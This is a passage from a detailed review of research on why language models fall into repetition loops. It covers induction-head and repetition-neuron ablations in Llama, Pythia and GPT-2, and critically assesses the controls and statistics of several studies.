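The learning tests come from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). The model has to label a short sequence "Foo" if it follows a certain pattern and "Bar" if it doesn't. The labels are meaningless, so the model can only work out the rule from the examples in its prompt.

In the repetition task, the pattern is two alternating letters. A prompt opens with an instruction to classify each sequence, gives five or ten labelled examples such as "Y K Y K: Foo" and "I Y P X: Bar", and ends with "U Z U Z:". The correct next token is "Foo". In the recursion task, the pattern is one letter followed by three copies of another (V D D D), and in the centre-embedding task it is a five-letter mirror image (X B V B X). The last two tasks use pairs of words. The pattern is a fruit followed by an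 animal in one, as in "mango lion", and a vegetable followed by a vehicle in the other.

An induction head could solve these tasks the same way it continues a loop. At the final colon, it finds earlier colons and copies what followed them. But both labels have followed colons, so the head must give more weight to the colons that came after sequences resembling the current one. Crosbie and Shutova saw signs of this in the head of Llama 3 8B with the highest prefix-matching score. In a word task, its attention from the final colon went mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. From a fruit, it attended to the words that had followed other fruits, which is the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

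Both papers rank the heads by their average score over five sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated four times. Crosbie and Shutova use the standard prefix-matching score. Doan and colleagues describe their score in two conflicting ways. They first describe it as attention to tokens identical to the one the model should generate next, which agrees with the standard score. They then describe it as the attention that each token places on its own previous occurrence, which would pick out self-finding heads instead. They probably used the first, since they say they follow Crosbie and Shutova and their removals had similar effects.

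Scores also depend on who computed them. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B scored 0.3 or more, though a few reached 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 over all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same arrangement of heads. The two figures seem unlikely to describe the same quantity. Taking the top 3% of heads avoids part of this problem because it depends only on how the heads rank.

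### Thirty-one heads

Doan and colleagues report recall, the share of sequences of each kind (patterned or patternless) that the model labels correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, removing the top 3% of heads cut recall on patterned sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points in the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points in the word tasks. Recall on patternless sequences rose. They write that the drop came from removing three heads, but their tables list the same figures for removing 3% of heads, which is 31 heads.

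Each test set contains equal numbers of the two kinds, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. The table below compares this average with the accuracy loss that Crosbie and Shutova measured in Llama 3 8B, also with ten examples and 3% of heads removed. All figures are percentage points.

| Task | Recall, patterned | Recall, patternless | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, Llama 3 |
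|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 | −40 |
| Recursion | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29 | −39 |
| Centre-embedding | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 | −30 |
| Fruit and animal | −53.1 | +3.2 | −25 | −30 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | −63.2 | +18.3 | −22 | −32 |

The last row compares two different word tasks, because Crosbie and Shutova's second word task also used body parts and instruments. Crosbie and Shutova also counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one, while Doan and colleagues required the model to write the right label.

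Doan and colleagues take the better recall on patternless sequences as a sign that the model has lost a bias towards seeing patterns. But a model that answered "Bar" to everything would also have perfect recall on these sequences, without having learned anything. The results with 1% of heads removed, about ten, make this explanation more likely. Recall on patterned letter sequences hardly changed, but recall on patternless ones fell by 38 to 47 points, so the model was labelling far too many sequences "Foo". In both cases the model tells the classes apart less well, and the label it favours depends on how many heads are removed.

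For the same reason, removing 1% of the heads does more harm than Doan and colleagues suggest in their summary. They call the drop modest, but that is true only of patterned sequences. Accuracy on the letter tasks fell by 16 to 23 points with 1% of the heads removed, at least three quarters of the drop with 3% removed.

Removing 3% of heads at random changed recall on patterned sequences by no more than about 5 points with ten examples, so the heads with high scores clearly matter more than others in this test. Crosbie and Shutova used a stricter control, drawing the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. In Llama 3, removing these random heads lowered performance by 1 to 12 points on the five tasks, compared with 30 to 40 points for removing the induction heads.

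They also tested whether the heads matter because of their induction behaviour by leaving them in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter tasks with ten examples, blocking this attention in 3% of Llama 3's heads lowered accuracy by 28 to 33 points, most of the drop caused by full removal. In InternLM2, a model with 20 billion parameters, blocking lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 27 points, compared with 16 for removal. This may be because a blocked head spreads its attention over the remaining tokens and could add misleading information from them, while a removed head contributes only its average output.

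This is stronger evidence than removal alone that these heads help the model learn from examples by copying what followed a similar token. Loops rely on the same copying, which explains why the benefit is hard to separate from the fault.

### The loss on ordinary tasks

Crosbie and Shutova repeated the removal on standard language tests, which are closer to how people use language models than letter patterns are. They measured how much better a model does with ten examples than with none. In Llama 3, removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut this gain by 64% on a test of whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the loss was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than the intact model did with none.

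In both models and nearly all the tests, removing induction heads hurt ten-example performance more than zero-example performance, and removing random heads showed no such pattern. On a hate-speech test, however, removing induction heads from Llama 3 was no worse than removing random ones. In InternLM2, removing a random 3% of heads appeared to do more harm than removing induction heads on a test of pronoun reference, partly because the random removal raised the zero-example score.

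### A hundred texts that looped

Doan and colleagues then took 100 texts in which the model had fallen into repetition under greedy decoding. They had it write each text again, removing the heads only once it reached the point where the repetition had begun.

Removing the top 3% of heads sharply reduced the number of texts that looped. But removing larger shares brought loops back, and removing random heads also reduced looping somewhat. Both results weaken the case that induction heads cause loops.

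Removing random heads may have reduced looping simply by disturbing the model. All 100 texts had looped, so the number of looping texts could only fall. Any disturbance can push greedy decoding onto another continuation, and some of those continuations will not loop. Replacing two tokens was enough to break the loop in most of Lee and colleagues' texts, so removing random heads could break many loops even if those heads had no part in causing them. Doan and colleagues conclude instead that many kinds of heads contribute to repetition. That is possible, but their experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

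The effect specific to induction heads is the difference between removing them and removing an equal number of random heads. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 texts loop in the intact model, 40 still loop without the induction heads, and 70 still loop without the random heads. Removing induction heads stops 60 loops and removing random heads stops 30, so the effect specific to induction heads is 30 loops. Doan and colleagues did find a larger reduction for induction heads, so the causal claim still holds, but the total fall in loops overstates their effect.

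Because the test used only texts that had already looped, it also could not show whether removing the heads started loops in texts that had been fine. A fair test would compare the share of texts that loop in a fresh sample, with and without the heads.

A random control can also mislead if it doesn't closely match the heads being tested. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better several models predict a block of random tokens the second time they see it. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. But in GPT-Neo, removing random control heads destroyed 63.5% of the gain when the controls matched the tested set in size, and 97.1% when they matched it layer by layer. If induction heads are in layers where removing almost any head does harm, comparing them with random heads from the whole model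 makes them look more special than they are. Doan and colleagues say they chose their control heads at random, but don't mention matching the layers.

The return of loops after larger removals could mean, as they suggest, that only a small group of heads is responsible. This would explain why removing more heads brings no further benefit, but not why repetition increases again. Damage to the model better explains the increase. Doan and colleagues found broken outputs in the learning tests as they removed more heads from Llama 3.1. A damaged model could fall into cruder loops, such as the immediate repeats that Bajaj and colleagues saw become more probable, and a count of repeated sequences would not distinguish these from the original loops.

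The experiment also can't separate the heads' role in starting a loop from their role in sustaining one, because it turns the heads off just as a phrase is about to appear for the second time and keeps them off from then on.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Targeting feed-forward neurons might allow finer control than targeting attention heads, because a model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, while even a large model has only hundreds or thousands of heads. Hiraoka and Inui had already looked for neurons connected with loops in three English models and one Japanese model, each with about 2 to 3 billion parameters.

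They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model. A text counted as looping if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron $n$, they averaged its activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began ($a_n$) and over the first 30 tokens of the repetition ($\bar{a}_n$), then took the difference:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

The neurons with the largest differences are the repetition neurons. Only a few stand out. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the strongest ones become more active as the repetition continues. By itself, this is weak evidence that they cause repetition, since a neuron that only detected repeated text would behave the same way.

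So Hiraoka and Inui tried turning the repetition neurons both off and on. When they set these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition, up to 25% of 100 new looping texts stopped looping, or 35% with the best settings. Setting random neurons to zero had less effect. In one text, Gemma was listing the features of a home as short questions and began repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons off, it wrote that question once and continued in ordinary sentences.

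When they instead added 1 to the activity of the same neurons in texts that had not looped, many texts began to loop. Adding 1 to random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so disturbing a model can cause repetition as well as stop it. Silencing had a weaker effect in the larger Gemma-7B, so the results may not hold for models much bigger than those tested.

Hiraoka and Inui found only a loose match between the layers where repetition neurons are common and those where induction heads are common. If the neurons simply responded to the heads, one might expect both to be common in the same or neighbouring layers. They identified the heads from attention in the models' own looping texts rather than on random tokens. Gemma-2B's neurons and induction heads share two peaks, but the heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and the neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and Llama 3.2 there was no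 strong alignment, and some of the early groups of neurons lined up with self-finding heads instead.

A head in layer 14 can still influence a neuron in layer 18 despite this mismatch, because the residual stream can carry information through many layers. But the mismatch means that the positions of the two components provide little evidence of a connection, so that evidence has to come from interventions.

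### Do the heads drive the neurons?

Doan and colleagues used the same method to look for repetition neurons in Llama 3.1. They tested 250 at a time from the first, middle and last fifths of the layers. Silencing the early group had almost no effect on patterned sequences. With ten examples, silencing the middle group lowered recall by 1.5 to 7 points, and silencing the late group lowered it by 38 to 68 points. The late group makes up about one in 1,800 of the model's neurons, yet silencing it did nearly as much damage as removing the induction heads.

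They then removed the top 3% of heads and silenced the 250 late neurons at the same time. Recall on patterned sequences fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks, with a largest drop of 96. Removing random heads and silencing random neurons together had almost no effect. They infer from this that induction heads detect the repeated structure and then activate the neurons, which make the model repeat it.

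The joint result fits a cascade, but it fits other arrangements equally well. In the strictest cascade, the neurons would act only on the output of the induction heads, so silencing the neurons after removing the heads would cause no further loss. The joint loss on the recursion task would then have stayed at 77 points, the loss from removing the heads alone.

Suppose the heads and neurons work separately, so that removing the heads cuts recall by the same proportion whether or not the neurons are silenced. If recall starts near 100, removing the heads leaves 23% of it and silencing the neurons leaves 44%. Doing both would leave about 10%, a loss of 90 points, which is close to what Doan and colleagues report. But a cascade in which each removal blocks only part of the signal would also leave about 10%, so the size of the joint loss doesn't show whether the heads act through the neurons.

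Hiraoka and Inui's experiments are also compatible with influence in the opposite direction, from repetition neurons to attention heads. When they activated repetition neurons in the middle of a sentence, Gemma finished the sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. Only attention heads can retrieve those earlier words, so neurons in the middle layers may have prompted heads in later layers to do so. A direct test would be to remove the induction heads during a loop and record whether the repetition neurons become inactive, then deactivate the neurons and record whether later heads attend less to the earlier copies.

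### Silencing the middle layers

Removing the induction heads reduced loops, and silencing the late neurons reduced them by up to 40%, but both ruined performance on the pattern tasks. Doan and colleagues call this counterproductive and recommend silencing the 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers instead. This also reduced loops in the 100 texts, and it lowered recall on patterned sequences by at most 7 points.

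That loss is small next to the 53 to 77 points lost by removing induction heads. But removing random heads also reduced loops somewhat, with a loss of at most about 5 points. The middle neurons are an improvement only if intervening on them stops clearly more loops than a random disturbance with an equally small loss.

The compromise was also tested on two practical tasks, though some of the results are weak evidence. On SST-2, the intact Llama 3.1 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.889 with five examples. Silencing the middle neurons left the score at 0.896, while silencing the late neurons lowered it to 0.857. But the intact model scored 0.891 with no examples, so it gained nothing from them, and this test could hardly show a loss of in-context learning. Llama 2 13B provides a better test, because five examples raised its score from 0.810 to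 0.942. Silencing its middle neurons left the score at 0.938, so nearly all the benefit remained. Silencing its late neurons left it at 0.937, so they weren't essential here either.

The other task was to translate 1,050 Czech, German and Chinese sentences from the WMT19 collection into English. Doan and colleagues scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. In Llama 3.1, silencing the middle neurons changed the score by less than 1 point for every language, with or without examples. Silencing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

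That contrast between middle and late layers is much weaker in the other two models. When Doan and colleagues silenced the late neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, its zero-example translations improved by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all three languages, and its translations with examples changed by less than 1 point. In Llama 2 13B, every score changed by less than 1 point. They also write that silencing late neurons lowered a second measure of translation quality in 17 of 18 comparisons, but their table shows a fall in only 11. The damage from silencing late neurons is thus well established for translation in Llama 3.1 and doubtful elsewhere.

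The translation results don't show that the compromise reduces repetition in practice, either. One measure is the proportion of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which should rise if a model repeats itself less. In Llama 3.1, silencing the middle neurons lowered it very slightly for every language. Translations of single sentences are probably too short for loops to be common, so the main evidence that the method works is still the 100 looping texts. A later section describes neuron edits in a newer model, Gemma 4.

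### What head removal costs in recall and accuracy

Several papers from 2026 use other measures of the damage caused by removing heads. Their results show that this damage depends on the task and the number of heads removed, and that it is not always specific to induction heads.

Copying a list exactly is one of the tasks most impaired by removing induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues gave models ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the tenth. They measured the probability that the model followed each letter with the correct next one. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this probability fell from 0.98 to 0.28 after they removed 50 induction heads, about 5% of the model's attention heads. Removing 50 random heads left it at 0.90. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the same removal of induction heads reduced it from 0.97 to zero,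 while removing random heads did no harm.

At 100 heads, however, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing induction heads. Qwen's probability fell to zero either way, and Llama's fell to 0.21, compared with 0.12 without its induction heads. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads already did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. So head removal provides evidence about induction heads in particular only within a limited range. Above that range, the model may simply be broken, which is another reason for caution about the loops that came back in Doan and colleagues' larger removals.

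Removing fewer heads at random does little harm to general ability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by less than 3% on most standard tests. The largest loss was 6%, on school mathematics problems, with an uncertainty about as large as the loss. In the same paper, removing the five heads most important to those problems lowered scores on them by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the differences between Doan and colleagues' results and Crosbie and Shutova's.

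Removing induction heads can also make a model copy the wrong token. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) placed five short sequences far apart in a long random text. Each sequence had its own first and last token, but all five shared the same middle token. The researchers then repeated the first two tokens of one sequence. An intact transformer usually gave the highest probability to the token that had completed that sequence. Without its top induction heads, it often spread the probability over the endings of the other sequences. Counting loops would not detect this error, because the model still copies from its context, but often from the wrong part.

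In 13 of 16 comparisons in a simpler test from the same paper, removing induction heads reduced the probability of the correct next token more than removing random heads did. The median difference was only 0.000035, though many of the probabilities were about 0.001. The effect is fairly consistent in direction, but its size is not much of a guide to everyday use.

### Other heads that learn from examples

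Like induction heads, function-vector heads help a model learn from its prompt. They carry a compressed representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word", rather than a particular token to copy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models and found that function-vector heads contribute most of the learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change function during training.

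Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, found a similar gap on a task close to Crosbie and Shutova's. Seventeen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to complete abstract patterns, for example by continuing AAABAAA with B, after three solved examples. Compared with removing random heads, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 43 more points, and removing heads that attend to the repeated elements lowered it by up to 11 more. They chose the second group by its attention in these short patterns, not by prefix-matching score, so it may not consist of induction heads. Removing a third group of heads did less damage than removing random heads, which shows that a random control includes heads of very different importance.

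These results leave open whether loops can be reduced with less harm to learning from examples. Crosbie and Shutova, like Doan and colleagues, selected heads by prefix-matching score alone, so their lists may include heads that also carry function vectors. Some of the learning lost when they removed these heads may have depended on the function vectors. If so, removing only the heads that just perform induction would do less harm, though it might also stop fewer loops.

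*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes this separation and finds that the remaining induction heads still matter. It tests three models, one of which is "looped", meaning it runs its text through the same layers more than once (this is unrelated to repetition loops). On 19 tasks with a few examples, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all three models. But removing induction heads did more to reduce how much a model benefits from having more earlier text. In two of the models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. A test that scores only the first word of an answer would therefore underestimate the harm from removing induction heads. That harm would be greatest in long outputs, where a model also has the most earlier text to repeat.

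## The same loop reached in two ways in Pythia

Wang and colleagues told Qwen to repeat a word, while Doan and colleagues waited for Llama 3.1 to start repeating on its own. Both groups attributed the repetition to induction heads. To test whether the two kinds of repetition have the same cause, Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions Are Not All Alike*, made a model write the same loop from two kinds of prompt and compared its internal activity. They conclude that the mechanisms differ. If so, heads that drive repetition on request may matter much less when a model starts repeating on its own.

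### One loop from two prompts

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 24 layers and 384 attention heads. The research group EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. In the natural condition, Mahaut and Franzon gave the model ordinary sentences from the Pile and let it continue each one by greedy decoding. About 82% of the 16,000 sentences led to repetition.

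They divide each loop into cycles. A cycle is one pass through the repeated sequence. If the sequence is $c$ tokens long, then from some position on, every token is the same as the one $c$ positions earlier:

$$x_{t+c} = x_t$$

The cycle length is the smallest $c$ for which this holds. In Pythia-1.4B, cycles averaged about 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Dividing the text this way lets researchers follow the same token from one cycle to the next.

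In the prompted condition, the researchers removed the original sentence and gave the model the repeating sequence twice. The model continued the repetition every time. In one example, the natural prompt was "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", and the model wrote "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" over and over. It wrote the same loop when prompted with the Mortal Kombat line.

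Both conditions produce the same words, so wording can't explain a difference inside the model. This matters because loops vary in length and in how predictable their words are, and Xu and colleagues found that more probable sentences reinforce themselves more strongly. If one condition had produced film titles and the other strings of digits, any difference inside the model might have come from the words themselves.

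The contexts differ, however. In the natural condition, the attention heads can still attend to the original sentence, while in the prompted condition the context contains only copies of the cycle. A third condition, with an unrelated sentence followed by two copies of the cycle, would show how much of any difference in the results comes from the extra text.

The film example also shows that natural loops can involve copying from the start. The words "720p HD Free Download" were already in the prompt, so the model probably copied them and supplied only a new title.

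### Scoring a head by the token it favours

To find out which heads push towards repetition, Mahaut and Franzon translate each head's output into scores for tokens. They take the calculation that normally turns the final residual stream into logits and apply it to one head's output alone, which gives the tokens that this head would raise or lower if its output went straight to the end. Its preference is the difference between the score for the token that continues the loop and the score for one that leaves it. In simplified form,

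$$d_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{continue}} - u_{\text{leave}})$$

where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and the two $u$ vectors are the ones that turn the stream into logits for the two tokens. If a head adds 0.9 to the logit of the continuing token and 0.2 to that of the other, $d_h$ is 0.7 and the head favours the loop. A negative value means that it favours leaving.

Four heads in Pythia-1.4B illustrate the pattern. L4H4 stands for head 4 of layer 4, and so on.

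| Head | Natural loops | Prompted loops |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Active, but peaks only after two cycles | Active |
| L9H9 | Active, but peaks only after two cycles | Active |
| L8H12 | Active | Not active |
| L10H2 | Not active | Active |

Apart from these four, natural loops used many heads across the network from early on, while prompted loops relied on a few. Only prompted loops involved heads that opposed the repetition, perhaps by copy suppression. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes this mechanism in GPT-2 Small as lowering the score of a predicted token that has already appeared. The opposing heads became more active as the loop continued. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that these heads hold back competing continuations but say their exact role is uncertain.

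All of this evidence is correlational. The score measures what a head's output favours during a loop, but not whether the loop would end without that head. It also counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it leaves out anything L4H4, an early head, causes in the nearly twenty layers above it. A previous-token head could score close to zero even though the induction circuit needs it, so the few heads that stand out in prompted loops may not be the whole circuit.

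The score also does not show where a head attends. L4H4 and L9H9 favour the repeated token once there is something to copy, as copying heads should, but a self-finding head could sometimes do this too. Identifying them as induction heads would also require their prefix-matching scores.

It is equally possible that some of the heads that differ between the conditions are induction heads. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in how they work when the current token has occurred several times with several possible successors. The heads attend differently to successive repeats of a phrase, and one of them changes its behaviour as the repeats accumulate. A natural prompt and a bare list of copies contain different sets of successors, so L8H12 and L10H2 could both be doing induction and still respond to different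 contexts. Their separate roles in Pythia show that the model uses different heads, but not that it uses different procedures.

### The smallest and largest models

Mahaut and Franzon repeated the analysis on a smaller and a larger Pythia model, with 1,000 sentences instead of 16,000. Showing the model a sequence twice led to a loop every time, at every model size. Natural prompts led to a loop in 98.9% of cases in Pythia-70M, 82.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 83.1% in Pythia-6.9B.

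The two conditions looked much more alike in the 70-million-parameter model, which looped most often. The model relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions, and their activity jumped at the second cycle, as expected of heads that need an earlier copy to match. So, at least by this measure, its natural loops did depend on an identifiable pair of heads. Its cycles were also very short, which may have made them easier for two heads to sustain.

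The 6.9-billion-parameter model resembled Pythia-1.4B. Several heads opposed repetition in prompted loops, and there were hints of broader activity in natural ones. To save memory, Mahaut and Franzon ran this model at reduced numerical precision and followed the heads for only six cycles. They advise caution about the results.

The paper takes the looping rates of the three models as confirmation that smaller models repeat more, but the figures support this only for the smallest model. Between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters the rate rose by 0.6 points. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this rise is not evidence of a change.

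### Confidence in the first cycles

The model also became confident earlier in natural loops, concentrating its probability on a few tokens from the early cycles on. In prompted loops, its probability was much more spread out at first, and its confidence rose markedly around the second cycle. In later cycles, confidence was high in both conditions.

Mahaut and Franzon interpret the late rise in the prompted condition as the point where the context contains enough structure to activate the copying heads. That is plausible, but the design probably explains at least some of the early gap between the conditions. In the natural condition, greedy decoding produced the first cycle, so every token in it was the one the model gave the highest probability. In the prompted condition, the researchers supplied the first copy without the sentence that had led to it. A model is unlikely to give "Mortal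 Kombat" a high probability with nothing before it. The early gap would therefore appear even if the same copying mechanism took over in both conditions from the second cycle.

A better comparison would begin at the third cycle, when both contexts contain two complete copies. The probabilities are already converging by then, and Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the mechanisms may become more similar as the repeated text fills the context.

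### What top-p sampling can break

They then tested how well the loops persist under random sampling. Top-p sampling draws the next token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With $p = 0.6$, the first two remain, and the model picks between them with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. With $p = 0.4$, only the first remains, which is the same as greedy decoding. With $p = 1$, the model samples from the whole vocabulary.

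Mahaut and Franzon varied the number of cycles in the context before switching on sampling. They recorded whether the sampled text still repeated, and used ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, to compare its cycles with those from greedy decoding.

With $p$ below 0.5, almost all the texts still repeated, even after few cycles, but they often repeated something different. Overlap with the greedy cycle fell below 0.5 in both conditions and below 0.25 in the natural one. When the context already contained more cycles, sampling was much less effective at stopping repetition, as expected from self-reinforcement. Prompted loops then stayed close to the original text even at high $p$, while natural loops tended to keep repeating but with different words.

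In the film example, the Mortal Kombat prompt produced identical output at $p$ = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The Justice League prompt, by contrast, produced a loop about Justice League instead of Mortal Kombat at $p$ = 0.2, and text that did not repeat at $p$ = 1.

This test is not fully independent of the confidence measurements. If the most probable token has a probability of at least $p$, it is the only candidate, and sampling cannot leave the loop at that step. So if every token in a cycle has a probability above 0.5, every setting of $p$ below 0.5 reproduces the cycle exactly, whichever part of the model made those tokens so probable. At $p = 1$, the chance of repeating the cycle is the product of its token probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' formula, so a small difference in confidence can look like a large difference in stability.

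The change of content in natural loops is more informative because it shows that the tendency to repeat is not tied to one sequence. A model pushed out of one loop soon finds another. Mahaut and Franzon attribute this to many heads that draw on the wider context, but the leftover sentence offers a simpler explanation. When sampling disturbed the Mortal Kombat loop, the model turned to the Justice League title. An ordinary copying head could have done this, because the natural prompt contained both titles, while the other prompt contained only Mortal Kombat.

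Top-p sampling changes how tokens are chosen but does not alter the heads. It can establish that natural loops are less stable in content, which is a causal result about behaviour, but the claim that a different set of heads causes this instability rests on correlations between heads and loops.

### Repetition as a fallback

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models loop without being asked to because repetition is one of the behaviours they fall back on when they are uncertain. The others are degenerate text, which is poor or empty without repeating exactly, and hallucination, which is fluent but false. Ivgi and colleagues compared models from the same families and found that those with more parameters, more training text or instruction tuning consistently shifted from repetition to degenerate text and then to hallucination. Within a single output, even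 the best models they tested shifted in the opposite order as uncertainty grew, from hallucination to degenerate text and then to loops.

This uncertainty is compatible with the high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured in natural loops if the uncertainty comes before the loop and the confidence comes with it. The film example supports this. At $p = 0.2$, the sampled text began with "The" where the greedy text began with "Mortal". The first token of "Mortal" must have had a probability below 0.2, or it would have been the only candidate. The model had only a weak preference about which film came next, and greedy decoding turned that preference into an endless loop. Pipis and colleagues saw the same order of events in reasoning models.

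Under the fallback account, sampling may also be a limited remedy. Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling reduces repetition but increases hallucinations, which are harder to detect. Sampling may therefore replace a loop with an invented fact, which would look like an improvement if only repeated sequences were counted.

Their evidence concerns behaviour and doesn't identify any component. A model could fall back on repetition because its induction heads are the only parts that clearly favour a particular next token. The fallback account and the induction account would then describe the same event. The repetition could also come from a cruder mechanism that doesn't involve matching earlier text.

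### Early in training

The later version of Mahaut and Franzon's paper favours the second possibility. The first version left open how the two kinds of repetition develop during training. In the later abstract, Mahaut and Franzon report that prompted repetition relies on a dedicated network of heads that gradually specialises over training, whereas natural repetition appears early and has no defined circuit. They also report that attention in natural loops falls disproportionately on tokens that carry little information, which they interpret as a fallback for when the model cannot retrieve relevant context.

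The early appearance of natural loops in training doesn't rule out induction heads as their cause, because induction heads also form early. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference. Showing that natural loops can arise without induction heads would require finding them in a checkpoint saved before the heads formed.

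Some loops almost certainly arise without induction heads. A model that predicts each token from the current one alone has no induction heads and does not attend to earlier text, yet under greedy decoding it always loops unless it first produces an end-of-text token. Each token always leads to the same next token, and the vocabulary is finite, so the model must eventually repeat a token and then everything that followed it. Early in training, natural loops can therefore arise from poor use of context, but their early appearance does not establish whether a fully trained model still loops for that reason.

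The equation from Aoyama and colleagues uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads form. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models with the same values for both, so their induction heads should have formed at about the same point. In that case, timing cannot explain why Pythia-70M loops on nearly every sentence. The model more likely loops because it has learned less than the larger models about what could come next, as the fallback account holds.

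The finding about low-information tokens is harder to interpret. A head with no useful token to attend to must still attend somewhere, often to unimportant tokens, so this attention may come from idle heads and not contribute to the repetition. It would be evidence against copying heads as the cause mainly if it persisted after several cycles, when every token has earlier copies that an induction head could match.

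### Do copying heads only sustain natural loops?

Perhaps something other than copying heads starts a natural loop, and copying heads then keep it going. The late peaks of L4H4 and L9H9 fit this explanation, as does the convergence of the two conditions in later cycles. Doan and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 also fit, and they provide the causal evidence that the Pythia study lacks. In texts that had looped without an instruction to repeat, removing induction heads stopped more of the loops than removing random heads did.

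The first half of the reading, that something other than copying heads starts the loop, is less certain. A head that peaks after two cycles may already have contributed during the second, when new text becomes repetition. If the loop token and its rival were almost equally likely, a small contribution would have been enough to start the loop. The download link suggests that copying from the prompt can even help produce the first cycle.

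In Pythia-1.4B, many heads favour the repeated token, and their activity declines or levels off in later cycles while the model's confidence stays high. The most defensible interpretation is therefore that copying heads start contributing to natural loops after the loops have begun, and that other parts of the model also help sustain them.

How the contribution is spread across heads would matter for any attempt to weaken them. Suppose the loop token's logit is 4 higher than its closest competitor's. If two heads contribute 2 logits each, as might happen in a prompted loop, removing both eliminates the lead. If forty heads contribute 0.1 each, as might happen in a natural loop, removing two leaves a lead of 3.8. Removing a few heads would then disrupt copying that the user had asked for more than it disrupted unwanted loops. Doan and colleagues' results suggest that the contrast is weaker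 in Llama 3.1, where removing 31 heads stopped many natural loops. Removing L4H4 and L9H9 in both conditions after the same number of cycles, with matched random heads as a control, would show how far the contrast holds in Pythia.

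## Two results that point the other way

If induction heads sustain loops, removing them should make a model repeat less, as it did in Llama 3.1. But an independent researcher found that GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, repeated itself more without its strongest induction heads. Some models also drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to keep repeating a word, even though their context is full of copies and induction heads should keep the word going.

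### Removing six heads from GPT-2

The researcher, who posted the study on the forum LessWrong, noticed that removing the model's induction heads changed its first choice for the next token after "The capital of India is" from "home" to "India", a word already in the prompt.

The study tested whether this was a general pattern using a local repetition rate, which counts repeated tokens within windows of about 20 tokens and averages the results. Removing the top six induction heads raised the rate by 0.3065, while removing randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 0.0170. The size of these numbers suggests that the rate is a share of the window, in which case the rise is about six more repeated tokens in every 20.

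Most heads made no significant difference when removed alone. The rise in repetition was largest with about four heads removed and shrank as more were removed, perhaps because the output became too random even to repeat. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

The study then used activation patching to check that these heads were responsible. It put their original activity back into the ablated model and measured how much of the change disappeared. A recovery rate of this kind is

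$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{ablated}} - R_{\text{patched}}}{R_{\text{ablated}} - R_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $R$ is the local repetition rate. The result was 0.965. But a patch that puts back exactly what the ablation took out recreates the intact model, so the recovery is 1 by construction. The same would be true of any six heads whose removal changed the rate. The check therefore shows that restoring the heads undoes the ablation, but not whether repetition rose because the model had lost its copying or because the removal had damaged it in some other way.

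A more informative test would patch in the heads' activity from an unrelated text with nothing to copy. If that also brought repetition back to normal, the model needed only the heads' usual background output, not their copying. The India prompt gives some reason to suspect this, because removing these heads changed the answer even though none of the prompt's words occurs twice and a strict induction head therefore has nothing to match.

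### Why GPT-2 and Llama might disagree

The GPT-2 study and the one by Doan and colleagues differ in almost everything except the share of heads removed.

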